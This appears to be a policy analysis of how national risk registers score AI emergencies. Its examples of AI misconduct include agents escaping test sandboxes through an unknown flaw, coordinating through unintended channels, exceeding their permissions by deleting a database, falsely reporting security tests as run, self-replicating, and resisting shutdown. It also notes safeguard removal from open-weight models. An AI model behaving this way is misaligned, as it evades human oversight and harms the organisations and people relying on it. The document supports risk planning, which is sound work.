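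Defence Online (2026) reports seven new entries, including a cyber attack on police systems. The government's guide also describes seven, but that attack is not among them, so the real number may be eight.

Infosecurity Magazine describes a scenario in which destructive malware leaves a water company unable to see or control its own systems, and recovery could take several months. In the data infrastructure scenario, attackers break into one or more data centres and steal information. All three new cyber attack scenarios have a 5–25% chance of happening within two years and a moderate impact.

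The digital resilience failure is more serious. On the main matrix it scores 4 for both likelihood and impact, the same as severe space weather. Infosecurity Magazine gives its likelihood as 1% to over 25% and its impact as moderate to catastrophic, which probably reflects the uncertainty around those scores.

The UK government's risk register has no entry in which an AI system itself causes the emergency. In the guide, the government says it monitors how AI affects the risks in the register. It gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can automate and help less skilled people carry out. In its progress report, published on the same day as the register, the Cabinet Office discussed AI under "longer term challenges" and emphasised jobs, the economy, cyber attacks and fake videos that could divide communities.

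Officials could argue that the entry for digital resilience failure already covers an AI accident. An AI system that disabled thousands of computers by mistake would interrupt many of the same services, including communications, transport and banking. Under the 2019 screening rules, similar consequences were a reason not to add an entry.

The response might have to be quite different, though. Once engineers have withdrawn a faulty update, they only have to repair the computers it damaged, but an AI system might keep acting while they work. The government would then need to find where it was running, contact its operator and, if necessary, order a data centre to switch it off. Planners working from the 2024 outage would have no reason to include those steps.

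### How a chronic risk should change an acute one

AI can still affect the scores in the register, because the UK government requires risk owners to show at every update how chronic risks, including AI, worsen acute ones. For instance, the department responsible for a cyber attack entry would start with the existing scenario, ask whether AI had increased the number of capable attackers, made the attack more damaging or slowed the recovery, and then adjust its estimates. This arrangement is sensible because people who understand water systems or infectious diseases are well placed to judge what AI would change in their field.

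But a large change in the estimate may not change the score. Suppose that AI triples the chance of a certain attack within two years, from 6% to 18%. Both figures are in the 5–25% band, so the likelihood score stays at 4. If AI had tripled a 4% chance to 12%, the score would have risen from 3 to 4. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores how much AI has added to the danger. Officials could state beside each entry whether AI has changed the estimate, and by roughly how much.

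The rule also works only for risks that already have an entry, so if an AI system caused a new kind of emergency, no owner would exist to record it.

The government also refers risk owners to the Chronic Risks Analysis for an account of each chronic risk. Its AI entry covers criminals and terrorists using AI but leaves out loss of control, so an owner who followed it closely would find nothing about AI agents that cause harm without anyone telling them to.

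### Incidents and preparations

*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September, describes incidents in the summer of 2026 involving AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute reported the incidents. In one, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels that nobody had intended them to use. Some agents reached real computer systems outside the test, and some tried to get people to take action in the real world.

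Narayan stressed that all the incidents arose in testing or development. Some developers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, and some agents reached the real internet but continued to treat it as a simulation. He said that existing best practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, but also that the affected organisations had met their national cyber security standards. If both statements are true, meeting those standards is not enough to prevent such incidents, and risk assessors should not treat it as strong evidence of safety.

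The summer's incidents provide the kind of evidence that assessors often lack for new technologies, though they did not cause a national emergency and don't show how likely one is. Under the 2019 rules, a department could propose a new risk because of lessons from real events or a change in circumstances, and the incidents would seem to qualify on both grounds.

Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build a government capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents. More measures followed on 12 October in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026):

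- The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute would work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.
- The government would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses.
- It would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and to related rules, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control.

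The Cabinet Office briefly described loss of control as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". This was more than ministers had offered in March, but it would still cover both a minor lapse and a disaster. The government had promised to examine most of the measures but had not yet decided what to require.

In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the situation with the Industrial Revolution. Laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government created an inspectorate to enforce them. It began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts, and Narayan argued that the state needs both laws and people who understand the technology.

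Near-miss reporting could be the most useful of the October measures for risk assessment. Suppose organisations reported 40 cases a year in which an agent escaped its limits, and experts thought one in 2,000 such cases would become a national emergency. The annual probability would be about 40/2,000, or 2%. The one-in-2,000 figure would still be a judgement, but experts could test it by studying how each case ended and what had stopped it from getting worse. Assessors would have to be careful with trends, because reports would probably increase in the first few years even if incidents did not.

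On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for an international agreement that included quick reporting of incidents by developers.

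Burnham was speaking after a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Investigations were continuing, but he said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it. The bill would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government also promised an amendment committing it to review whether the bill's rules should cover its own services. It promised a national cyber security plan on 9 December.

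A duty to report attacks does not necessarily cover an accident in which an AI agent exceeds its instructions. The October proposals on near misses and loss of control could cover such accidents, but the amendment announced in November was on a different subject.

The government's AI Security Institute told Burnham in a letter that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had at first doubled every eight months, as reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved even faster. If the length doubled every five months, it would have grown about tenfold in the 17 months after the Chronic Risks Analysis came out. The government plans to publish its next analysis by the end of the current Parliament, which is too slow for a risk that changes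 at this speed.

### An acute emergency under a chronic heading

A risk can be both chronic and acute. AI can gradually change the job market and also cause a sudden accident, just as climate change is a slow process that makes individual heatwaves worse. Heatwaves have their own entry in the register, with a scenario and a score, but an AI accident does not seem to have one.

An AI accident fits the UK government's definition of an acute risk. The Cabinet Office said in October that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. This is a strong reason to plan ahead, because officials would have little time to decide who was in charge once an incident had started.

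Timing explains some of the inconsistency, because the register came out in July, before ministers had announced most of their preparations. But the science department's register already included loss-of-control scenarios in February, so timing doesn't explain all of it.

Giving AI an entry in the main assessment would have drawbacks. Officials would have to choose a scenario for a technology that might be very different a year later, and planners could come to rely too heavily on that scenario, as they did with influenza before Covid-19. The Cabinet Office is reviewing its method and considering using several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027. AI would suit this approach. One scenario could describe an agent that disrupts essential services by mistake, and another could describe a system that resists attempts to shut it down.

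Waiting for that review also has disadvantages. The government already funds a team to respond to AI incidents, but without a scenario it is hard to know how large the team should be or what it should practise. Officials update the classified assessment continuously, so they could add a provisional entry now and improve it later.

### Four ways to treat AI

The British, Swiss and American assessments show four treatments of AI. Britain uses three of them at once.

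| Treatment | Where it appears | What assessors produce |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Switzerland's 2025 list of 44 hazards | No AI scenario or score |
| Driver of other risks | British 2026 register, American assessment | Changes to the assessment of other hazards |
| Chronic risk | British Chronic Risks Analysis | A description without scores |
| Event in its own right | British AI risk register and incident planning | Scenarios, but ministers have given no scores |

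The Swiss list does not include AI, which is consistent with the rule that a hazard must already have done serious harm somewhere. The Swiss can still take AI into account when they judge how difficult a cyberattack would be. In 2025 they dropped data centre outages, a closely related hazard, from their list, but a year later the British added two entries on data infrastructure.

The summaries that other European countries sent to the European Commission in the 2023 cycle are weak evidence of what their governments think about AI now. A government worried about AI could have discussed it under cyber risks or disinformation, and the summaries predate AI agents that can work for days without supervision.

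The American researchers treated AI mainly as a driver of other hazards because it does harm through something else, such as a weapon or a failing power grid. This approach directs attention to hazards that already have experts and plans, but it does not count AI's total contribution to risk.

AI's effects on work, fairness and public trust are the strongest reason to call it a chronic risk, because they have no clear beginning or end. But officials left out of the AI entry the extreme risks and long time horizon that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had asked for. The entry also has no scores or dates, which makes it difficult to check later whether the officials were right.

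Officials who treat an AI incident as an event in its own right can give it an owner, a scenario and a response plan. There is good reason to do this for an AI system that causes a power cut and keeps acting against the wishes of the people trying to stop it, because restoring the power would not end the emergency. The usual objection is that a register should not have a separate entry for every possible cause of a power cut. That justifies leaving out an AI system that only helped criminals carry out a familiar attack, since the existing cyber entries can cover it.

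## What happens when AI is scored by a national method

The British government has written AI scenarios but has not published scores for them. In Australia, a charity has asked experts to rate AI threats on scales adapted from the British ones. A larger international study has since estimated how likely 24 AI risks are to end in catastrophe. Both produced alarming figures, but these don't measure quite what is needed for a national register.

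### The Australian stress test

Good Ancestors, a charity that works on long-term risks, published its AI Legislation Stress Test in August 2025. It set out to identify which AI risks existing regulators could not handle, a question raised by the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government. The charity surveyed 64 experts from universities, law firms and AI labs, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). Their fields included AI, cybersecurity, national security, public policy and law.

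The experts assessed five threats, which the charity defined in Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to a government consultation on cyber security:

- Unreliable agent actions: an AI agent pursues the right goal incompetently, for example by reporting security tests that it never ran.
- Unauthorised agent actions: an agent competently does something its user did not intend, such as breaking into a confidential database during market research.
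- Open-weight misuse: people remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download.
- Access to dangerous capabilities: AI makes it easier to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.
- Loss of control: an AI system escapes human control, for example by copying itself or improving its own abilities.

For each threat, the experts judged whether the government's current measures were adequate. They then estimated how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm could be if it occurred. Moderate harm started at 9 deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million in costs. In the table, "likely" means a chance of at least 55%, and "high impact" means at least 41 deaths, 81 casualties or A$200 million in costs.

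| Threat | Experts who found current measures inadequate | Experts who thought moderate or worse harm likely | Experts who expected high impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

For loss of control, 54% of the experts rated the severity "catastrophic", the highest level, which means more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or A$20 billion. "Catastrophic" was therefore the median rating. For dangerous capabilities, 42% chose this level, and for unauthorised agent actions only 9% did.

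*AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) reports a typical estimate of a 10–20% chance that loss of control would cause moderate or worse harm within five years. The estimate for access to dangerous capabilities, which the experts ranked as the top priority, was 40–50%.

The 18% in the table is the share of experts who thought the chance was at least 55%, which is a different measure from the 10–20% chance. Those experts alone would add about 10 percentage points to an average of everyone's estimates (0.18 × 55%), so the average may well have been above 20%.

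The Australian levels have the same limits for deaths as the British ones but different names. "Moderate" means 9 to 40 deaths in the Australian survey and 41 to 200 in the British register, and "significant" is also one level lower in Australia. The death limits are therefore a better basis for comparison than the names. Australia has about 28 million residents, fewer than Britain, so a disaster there must kill a larger share of the population to reach the same level. A disaster that killed one person in 50,000 would kill 1,380 people in Britain, which counts as catastrophic, but 560 in Australia, which is below the limit for that level.

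It is also unclear whether the experts were rating events or trends. Australians for AI Safety gave the severity figures as deaths per year, but British assessors score the total harm from one event. A threat that killed 300 people a year for five years would be below the catastrophic level each year but above it in total. Unreliable agents could cause A$20 million of damage through 1,000 separate mistakes costing A$20,000 each, none of which would be an emergency. This may be why so many experts thought that threat likely.

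Good Ancestors campaigns for an Australian AI law and helped to organise Australians for AI Safety, which publicised the results. This is a reason to check the experts' actual answers before using the figures, though it doesn't make those answers wrong.

### Comparing loss of control with a pandemic

In The Strategist, the researchers compared their results with the British risk assessment and concluded that loss of control was "comparable to pandemics in likelihood and consequence". At first glance, the British scores seem to support this. A 10–20% chance falls within the 5–25% band, which scores 4, and a catastrophic impact scores 5. The 2026 register gives a pandemic the same scores.

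But British assessors estimate the likelihood of the severe scenario itself. The Australian experts estimated the likelihood of any harm from 9 deaths upwards, then separately said how bad it could be. To get a British score, we need

chance of catastrophe = chance of moderate or worse harm × share of such events that are catastrophic

The survey provides the first number on the right but not the second. The table shows how much the second matters if the first is 15%, the middle of the experts' range.

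| Share of harmful events that are catastrophic | Chance of a catastrophe within five years | British likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 8.1% | 4 |
| 20% | 3% | 3 |
| 5% | 0.75% | 2 |
| 1% | 0.15% | 1 |

Loss of control belongs beside a pandemic only if at least a third of the harmful events would be catastrophic. The survey's 54% can't be used to test this, because it is a share of experts, not of events. Suppose every expert believed that 40% of events would be catastrophic and the other 60% would be spread evenly over the lower levels. If each chose the most likely level, all of them would answer "catastrophic", even though they expected most events to be less severe.

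The share could also be very low. If deaths followed the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier for epidemics, with a tail exponent of 1.2, only about 0.35% of events that killed at least 9 people would kill more than 1,000. The likelihood score would then be 1. Loss of control may not follow such a smooth pattern, though, because people might either stop a system quickly or fail to stop it at all.

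The researchers could still be right. One expert asked about "loss of control" may have pictured a system that nobody could stop, and given that a 10–20% chance. Another may have pictured an incident that cost a company A$20 million. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree. A survey could do the same by asking for a separate likelihood for each degree.

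Even if the two risks share a cell, they may differ greatly in size, because the top impact level has no upper limit. Loss of control could reach that level through economic damage without killing anyone, or it could kill far more people than a pandemic. We cannot tell from the survey which is more likely.

The researchers also thought some of the other AI threats were similar to attacks on infrastructure or large-scale chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The time periods differ here too, because British assessors look only two years ahead for attacks. If the annual chance stays the same, the 40–50% chance of access to dangerous capabilities over five years becomes about 18–24% over two, which would give it a likelihood score of 4 instead of 5. In the 2026 register, which came out after the survey, large-scale attacks have a chance of under 0.2% over two years. The AI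 figure is at least 90 times higher, mostly because the AI threat includes much smaller attacks.

A better survey would ask each expert for the chance of at least 9 deaths, at least 200, at least 1,000 and at least 100,000. The answers would show how quickly events become rarer as they get worse, and assessors could use them to find the likelihood of any scenario.

### What 272 experts thought about 24 risks

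Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland came closer to this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They asked experts to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert could therefore say that a risk would probably do moderate damage but had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe.

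The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries by emailing people in the field, asking them to nominate colleagues, using professional networks and opening a public form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through nominations, 163 completed the survey. The study used the Delphi method in three rounds from September to November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's ratings and anonymous reasons and could change their answers. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

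An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than US$100 billion in financial loss, or a global collapse of democracy. The experts considered two futures. Under "business as usual", governments and companies keep doing what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

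| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or countries | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. With mitigations, five were still above 10% and all 24 were above 5%. In its announcement, the University of Queensland (2026) said experts expected the higher figures "if no action is taken to reduce risk". This wording is too strong, because business as usual includes the efforts already under way.

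The definition of catastrophe makes these figures hard to use in a national register. A million deaths and a US$100 billion loss both count as catastrophic, but at the Swiss value of CHF 7.4 million per death, the deaths would cost more than 70 times as much. We cannot tell how much of a 21% estimate comes from mass death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever was easiest to quantify.

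The scale also has no level for financial losses between US$10 billion and US$100 billion. During testing, the researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophe from US$10 billion to US$100 billion because some AI risks already caused more than US$10 billion of damage a year, but they left the maximum for the level below at US$10 billion.

Officials would also have to convert global harm into national harm. Britain has about 0.84% of the world's population, so its share of a million deaths would be about 8,400, enough for the top impact score. It has roughly 3% of the world economy, so its share of a US$100 billion loss would be about US$3 billion, which would score only 4. A global catastrophe's British score can therefore depend on the kind of harm it does.

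We also cannot add up the 24 estimates, because the risks overlap heavily. A biological attack planned with AI could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon, and competition between developers could have made it possible. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were unrelated. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined chance, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the separate figures.

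Panels like this also attract people who are already worried about AI. The researchers chose specialists over people with a record of accurate forecasting, and specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme events. The researchers consider their results consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a large margin for a government, since in Britain a probability of 20% scores 4 and one of 2% scores 3. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects differences within the panel but not the possibility that the whole panel is too worried or not worried enough.

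The two studies aren't independent either. Alexander Saeri, who led the international study, contributed to the Australian survey, and Greg Sadler, the Australian survey's lead author, is one of the international study's many co-authors. Any agreement between the studies' results is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

MIT notes on the web page for its study *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. National registers don't set such limits. The British government publishes an estimated 5–25% chance of a pandemic that kills 840,000 people, and no rule requires it to reduce that chance below a fixed level. The AI estimates are a strong reason for governments to investigate further, but including them in a register would not trigger any particular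 action.

### An illustrative AI emergency

A national assessment starts from a specific emergency, and neither study scored one. The following scenario is an illustration, and its figures are not forecasts.

Thousands of organisations use AI agents from one supplier to manage their computer systems. The supplier updates the underlying model, and agents in several sectors begin making changes that nobody asked for. Over five days, hospitals lose access to patient records, a large bank cannot process payments, and two water companies can no longer monitor their equipment. Staff switch off some of the agents, but others keep running in data centres abroad. Sixty people die, mostly because of delayed treatment, and 300 are injured. The cost is £1.5 billion.

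**Listing the hazard.** An official proposing this scenario would have to show that it could happen, and there is some evidence that it could. Good Ancestors reports that an AI coding agent deleted a company's critical database without permission in July 2025. A year later, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The official would also need a department to take responsibility for the risk. The science department's AI register already includes loss-of-control scenarios, but other departments are responsible for most of the services in this one.

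**Writing the scenario.** The assessors need a duration, a list of affected services and a reason why the agents are hard to stop. They can use the incidents to describe how agents might behave, and ordinary computer failures to describe what might happen to the services. But the scenario's five days are a guess, and so is its combination of a hospital system, a bank and two water companies. That combination depends on how many essential services use agents from the same supplier and what those agents can change. An assessor would need to know both to judge whether the scenario would be a nuisance or a disaster.

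**Estimating the likelihood.** There is no record of such emergencies from which to calculate a rate, but assessors can break the scenario into steps.

| What has to happen | Existing evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exceed their instructions | The 2025 deletion and several incidents in 2026 | How often this happens in ordinary use |
| Many agents do so together | Hundreds of agents coordinated for days in one incident | Whether agents in separate organisations would fail together |
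| They disrupt essential services | Agents reached real systems they were not meant to reach | What access agents have to hospitals, banks and utilities |
| The disruption lasts for days | Experience of other computer failures | How long it would take to find and stop the agents |

The 2026 incidents are useful evidence that the first step is possible, but a poor guide to how often it would happen. Some of the test environments were misconfigured, and some of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, as Narayan told Parliament. The AI Security Institute had deliberately given its own agents internet access. An agent with a properly designed job might behave better, but an ordinary company may watch its agents less closely than a laboratory that is testing them.

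The number of incidents also means little without knowing how much agents are used. Ten incidents would be a serious problem if agents had done 10,000 tasks, but if they had done 10 billion, they would be more reliable than most human staff. For the last step, the AI Security Institute's experience is mildly reassuring, because it stopped the relevant work once it detected its incident. However, the Institute controlled the agents, and a hospital might not control a foreign supplier's agents.

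Suppose experts agree on the following ranges for the next five years. The chance that a fault spreads to many of a supplier's customers is 20–90%. If it does, the chance that it disrupts several essential services at once is 5–50%. If that happens, the chance that the disruption lasts for days is 10–50%. Then

lowest estimate = 20% × 5% × 10% = 0.1%

highest estimate = 90% × 50% × 50% = 22.5%

The lowest estimate scores 1 and the highest scores 4, so even if the experts agreed on every step of the scenario, four of the five likelihood scores would remain possible.

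**Estimating the impact.** Sixty deaths and 300 casualties each score 3, and a cost in the billions scores 4, so the overall impact is probably 4. Assessors have better evidence for the impact because a hospital without its records faces many of the same problems whatever caused the failure. In November 2026 the United States had a series of technology outages, including one in which the aviation authority grounded aircraft. *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026) reports that officials had found no cyberattack behind that order. Assessors could start from the delays and costs of such outages.

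Estimating how one failure would cause another is harder. *When digital systems fail*, by experts working with the United Nations disaster risk office (UNDRR), describes a large, escalating failure of digital systems as plausible and calls for better maps of how sectors depend on one another. DIGIT's *Are We Unprepared For Major Cyber Disruption?* (2026) describes a November 2026 House of Lords report that found weaknesses in Britain's critical infrastructure, cloud services and emergency planning. Old equipment may also slow recovery. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI finds more serious flaws in software.

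A single dot on the matrix would leave out almost everything the assessors had learned about the scenario. With an impact of 4, the scenario would share a cell with flooding and heatwaves if its likelihood were 2%, and with severe space weather if it were 10%. At 0.1%, it would be at the far left of the same row.

This much uncertainty is not a good reason to leave the scenario out. The government published its entry on digital resilience failure despite wide ranges for both likelihood and impact, and officials could present the AI scenario the same way.

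Existing preparations for common consequences would help a hospital work without computers and a water company deliver bottled water. Planners would still have to decide who could order the supplier to stop its agents, and how hospitals would know that the agents had been stopped. They could test this in an exercise without agreeing on how likely the scenario is. A survey of which essential services use agents, and from which suppliers, would probably improve the estimates more than another round of expert opinion. Planners could also use the results immediately.

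### Probabilities that change with each model

A river's flood risk changes over decades, but the risk from AI agents can change when a developer releases a new model. If the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every five months, it would increase 28-fold in two years and about 4,000-fold in five. The trend is unlikely to continue exactly, but a five-year risk estimate based on current models describes systems that will soon be out of date.

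The danger does not have to increase at the same rate. A more capable agent might find more ways around its limits, but it might also make fewer mistakes, and developers could improve their safeguards. The probability could therefore fall with one model and rise with the next.

Cyberattacks pose a similar problem, since attackers also acquire new tools. The two-year period British officials use for attacks would suit AI agents better than the five years used for other non-malicious risks, but even two years is long compared with the time between model releases. Assessors could record the abilities and safeguards their estimate assumes, then revise it when tests show that a new model has gone beyond them. Departments already update their assessments several times a year, so this would not require a new system.

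### Neither accident nor attack

An AI agent can break into a computer system because doing so helps it finish a lawful task. The event resembles an accident in that the user did not intend an attack, but unlike a faulty pump, the agent chose its method and may look for another if the first one fails. Good Ancestors points out a related difficulty in criminal law. A crime usually requires both a guilty act and a guilty mind, but here the agent commits the act and the user has no criminal intention.

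In Britain, classifying the event as an attack could lower its likelihood score, because officials would look two years ahead instead of five. Under the 2019 rules, they would also need evidence that somebody intended to carry it out, and there might be no such person.

A mistaken nuclear launch is also hard to classify, because leaders might order it deliberately after misreading the situation. The British government gave "nuclear miscalculation" its own entry, so an unusual cause doesn't have to prevent an assessment. For the loss of space services, officials instead wrote separate entries for deliberate disruption, accidents and severe space weather, which are all in the same cell of the 2026 matrix.

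Separate entries help people trying to prevent each cause, but during an emergency nobody may know the cause for days. Starks reports that Nick Andersen, the acting head of the US cyber security agency, responded to the November outages by urging organisations to prepare for all sorts of technology failures. For AI, the plan for the first hours should work whether the agents are faulty, under an attacker's control or pursuing a goal of their own.

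### One cause behind many risks

AI could contribute to cyberattacks, engineered diseases, power cuts and financial crises. It could make each of them a little more likely, and it could also make several happen at once.

Suppose three essential services each have a 2% chance of a long outage within five years. If the outages are unrelated, the chance that all three services fail in that period is 1 in 125,000. Now suppose that half of each service's risk comes from an AI agent they all use, and that when the agent fails, it disables all three. The chance of a triple failure is then just over 1 in 100, more than 1,000 times as high, although the likelihood score for each service has not changed.

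Severe space weather is the existing hazard most like AI, because one solar storm can disrupt power, satellites and aircraft at the same time. Scientists wrote a separate scenario for each kind of infrastructure, and the government made the science department responsible for coordinating work on the risk. Both steps could be taken for AI. But the results for space weather are mixed, since the National Audit Office found that officials had done little to test the response plans in exercises. AI would also need response plans that are tested, in addition to a coordinating department.

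Forecasters also disagree about which disasters to attribute to AI. In the survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some participants thought AI was involved in so many routes to catastrophe that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the main routes without AI were still substantial. Two experts could agree that the chance of a certain catastrophe is 3%, but one could attribute 2.7 percentage points of it to AI and the other only 0.6. A register entry for "AI catastrophe" would score 3 with the first figure and 2 with the second. Asking experts how much lower the total risk would be without AI would at least make this disagreement visible.

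### Emergencies that begin abroad

Most leading AI developers are outside Britain and Australia. A government could face an emergency caused by a model that was trained by a foreign company and is running in a data centre in a third country. Its officials might have no legal power over the company or the data centre.

National assessments already include hazards from abroad, such as volcanic ash, pandemics and radiation from foreign nuclear sites. Officials estimate the effects at home and plan for those. For radiation, they also rely on warnings from other countries. A convention signed after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster requires its members to notify one another of accidents that could send radiation across a border. A similar system could work for AI incidents if companies reported them quickly to their own governments.

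Unlike volcanic ash, AI may be something that somebody abroad can switch off, so it is useful for the plan to include their contact details. This also creates a risk that a foreign government or company will cut off a system that essential services need. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If a British hospital had depended on one of them, a measure meant to improve safety could have caused an outage. A scenario for sudden loss of access would be much easier to write than one for loss of control, and many of the same organisations would need to plan for it.

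### Harm without a clear end

British assessors score the total harm from an event, so they need to know when it ends. In the illustrative scenario, the disruption costs £300 million a day. After five days the total is £1.5 billion and the economic score is 4. If the agents kept causing the same damage for 60 days, the total would be £18 billion and the score would be 5. Total deaths would rise from 60 to 720, raising the score for deaths from 3 to 4.

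Some AI harm may be practically impossible to end, because once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), nobody can recall every copy. People can also remove the safeguards from their copies, and deleting the original would not remove these modified versions. In tests described by Good Ancestors, models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests before researchers removed their safeguards and about 95% afterwards.

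A pandemic has no definite end either. The UK government expects a future one to put extra pressure on health and care services for several years, but still gives it an entry with a scenario and a score. For AI, officials could score a fixed period, such as the first 30 days, and describe separately what would happen if the agents were still active afterwards. The score would leave out some long-term harm, but readers could see what it covered.

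They would also need a rule for declaring the emergency over. Health authorities normally declare an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, which is twice the longest usual incubation period. An AI agent has no incubation period, so engineers would have to search for remaining copies and check that the affected systems were safe to reconnect. But a hospital could not wait indefinitely for proof that every copy was gone.

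## Assessing AI risk outside the register

Officials who wanted to score an AI emergency could draw on a lot of existing work. Government institutes test new models, developers decide in advance when a model needs stronger safeguards, and the EU obliges the makers of the most advanced models to assess their risks. But most of this work assesses what an AI system can do and whether its safeguards are good enough. A national register requires an estimate of how likely a certain harm is within a set period, and even precise measurements of a system's capabilities don't provide one.

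### What the AI Security Institute tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Its staff use several methods:

- They set questions and hacking exercises that a computer can mark.
- They ask a model for longer work, such as instructions for a laboratory experiment, and score the result.
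- They put AI agents in simulated computer networks and see how far an attack gets.
- They ask specialists to break a model's safeguards.
- They compare people who use AI for a task with people who don't.

Between 2023 and 2025, the success rate on AISI's tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60%. Testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system, though one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much effort as the other.

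In July 2026 AISI reported that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a closed model gains a dangerous hacking ability today, criminals may therefore be able to download a model with the same ability within a year. That is well inside the two-year period over which British officials assess the risk of attacks.

AISI tells developers about weaknesses so that they can fix them before release, and shares its findings with departments to help protect critical infrastructure, as Narayan told Parliament in March 2026. He had been asked how AISI receives systematic information about AI incidents in that infrastructure, but he did not name a reporting channel. Earlier that month, when asked whether risk modelling for the most advanced AI was adequate, he described AISI's purpose without assessing the modelling. Departments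 therefore seem to get good information about what AI can do, but much less about how often it goes wrong in ordinary use.

AISI warns readers not to treat its trends report as a forecast, because its tests leave out many of the factors that determine real-world harm. AISI went further in its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. An assessor cannot put this judgement in a likelihood band, because "could" fits almost any probability and the sentence gives no date.

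The National Cyber Security Centre has advised that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, the Straits Times reports. This warning is closer to what a register needs because it specifies a target and a period, but assessors would still need a probability and a scale of damage.

### Developers' thresholds

Developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks are plans for managing risks as models become more capable. Many rely on "if-then" commitments, under which a company adds specified safeguards if a model reaches a specified dangerous capability.

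An AI company might, for example, set a threshold at the point where a model can give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. It would then test each new model before release and add safeguards if the model reached the threshold. In 2025 several companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that their models could give such help.

In British screening, the 2019 guidance let officials put a risk under review when they lacked the evidence to assess it. The companies, by contrast, treated a lack of evidence that their models were safe as a reason to act. Acting is the better default for a possible catastrophe, although it is easier when a safeguard is ready to use.

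National assessors could use the thresholds as signals. The department responsible for the risk of biological attacks could agree to review its estimate whenever a leading developer announced that a model had reached a relevant threshold. But the department would not learn from the announcement how many people wanted to misuse the model or how many of them the safeguards would stop.

Most of these commitments are voluntary, and developers under pressure to release quickly may be tempted to set thresholds that suit them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. It argues that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. This seems right, because a company can judge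 when its model needs a better filter but has no authority to decide how large a chance of disaster a country should accept.

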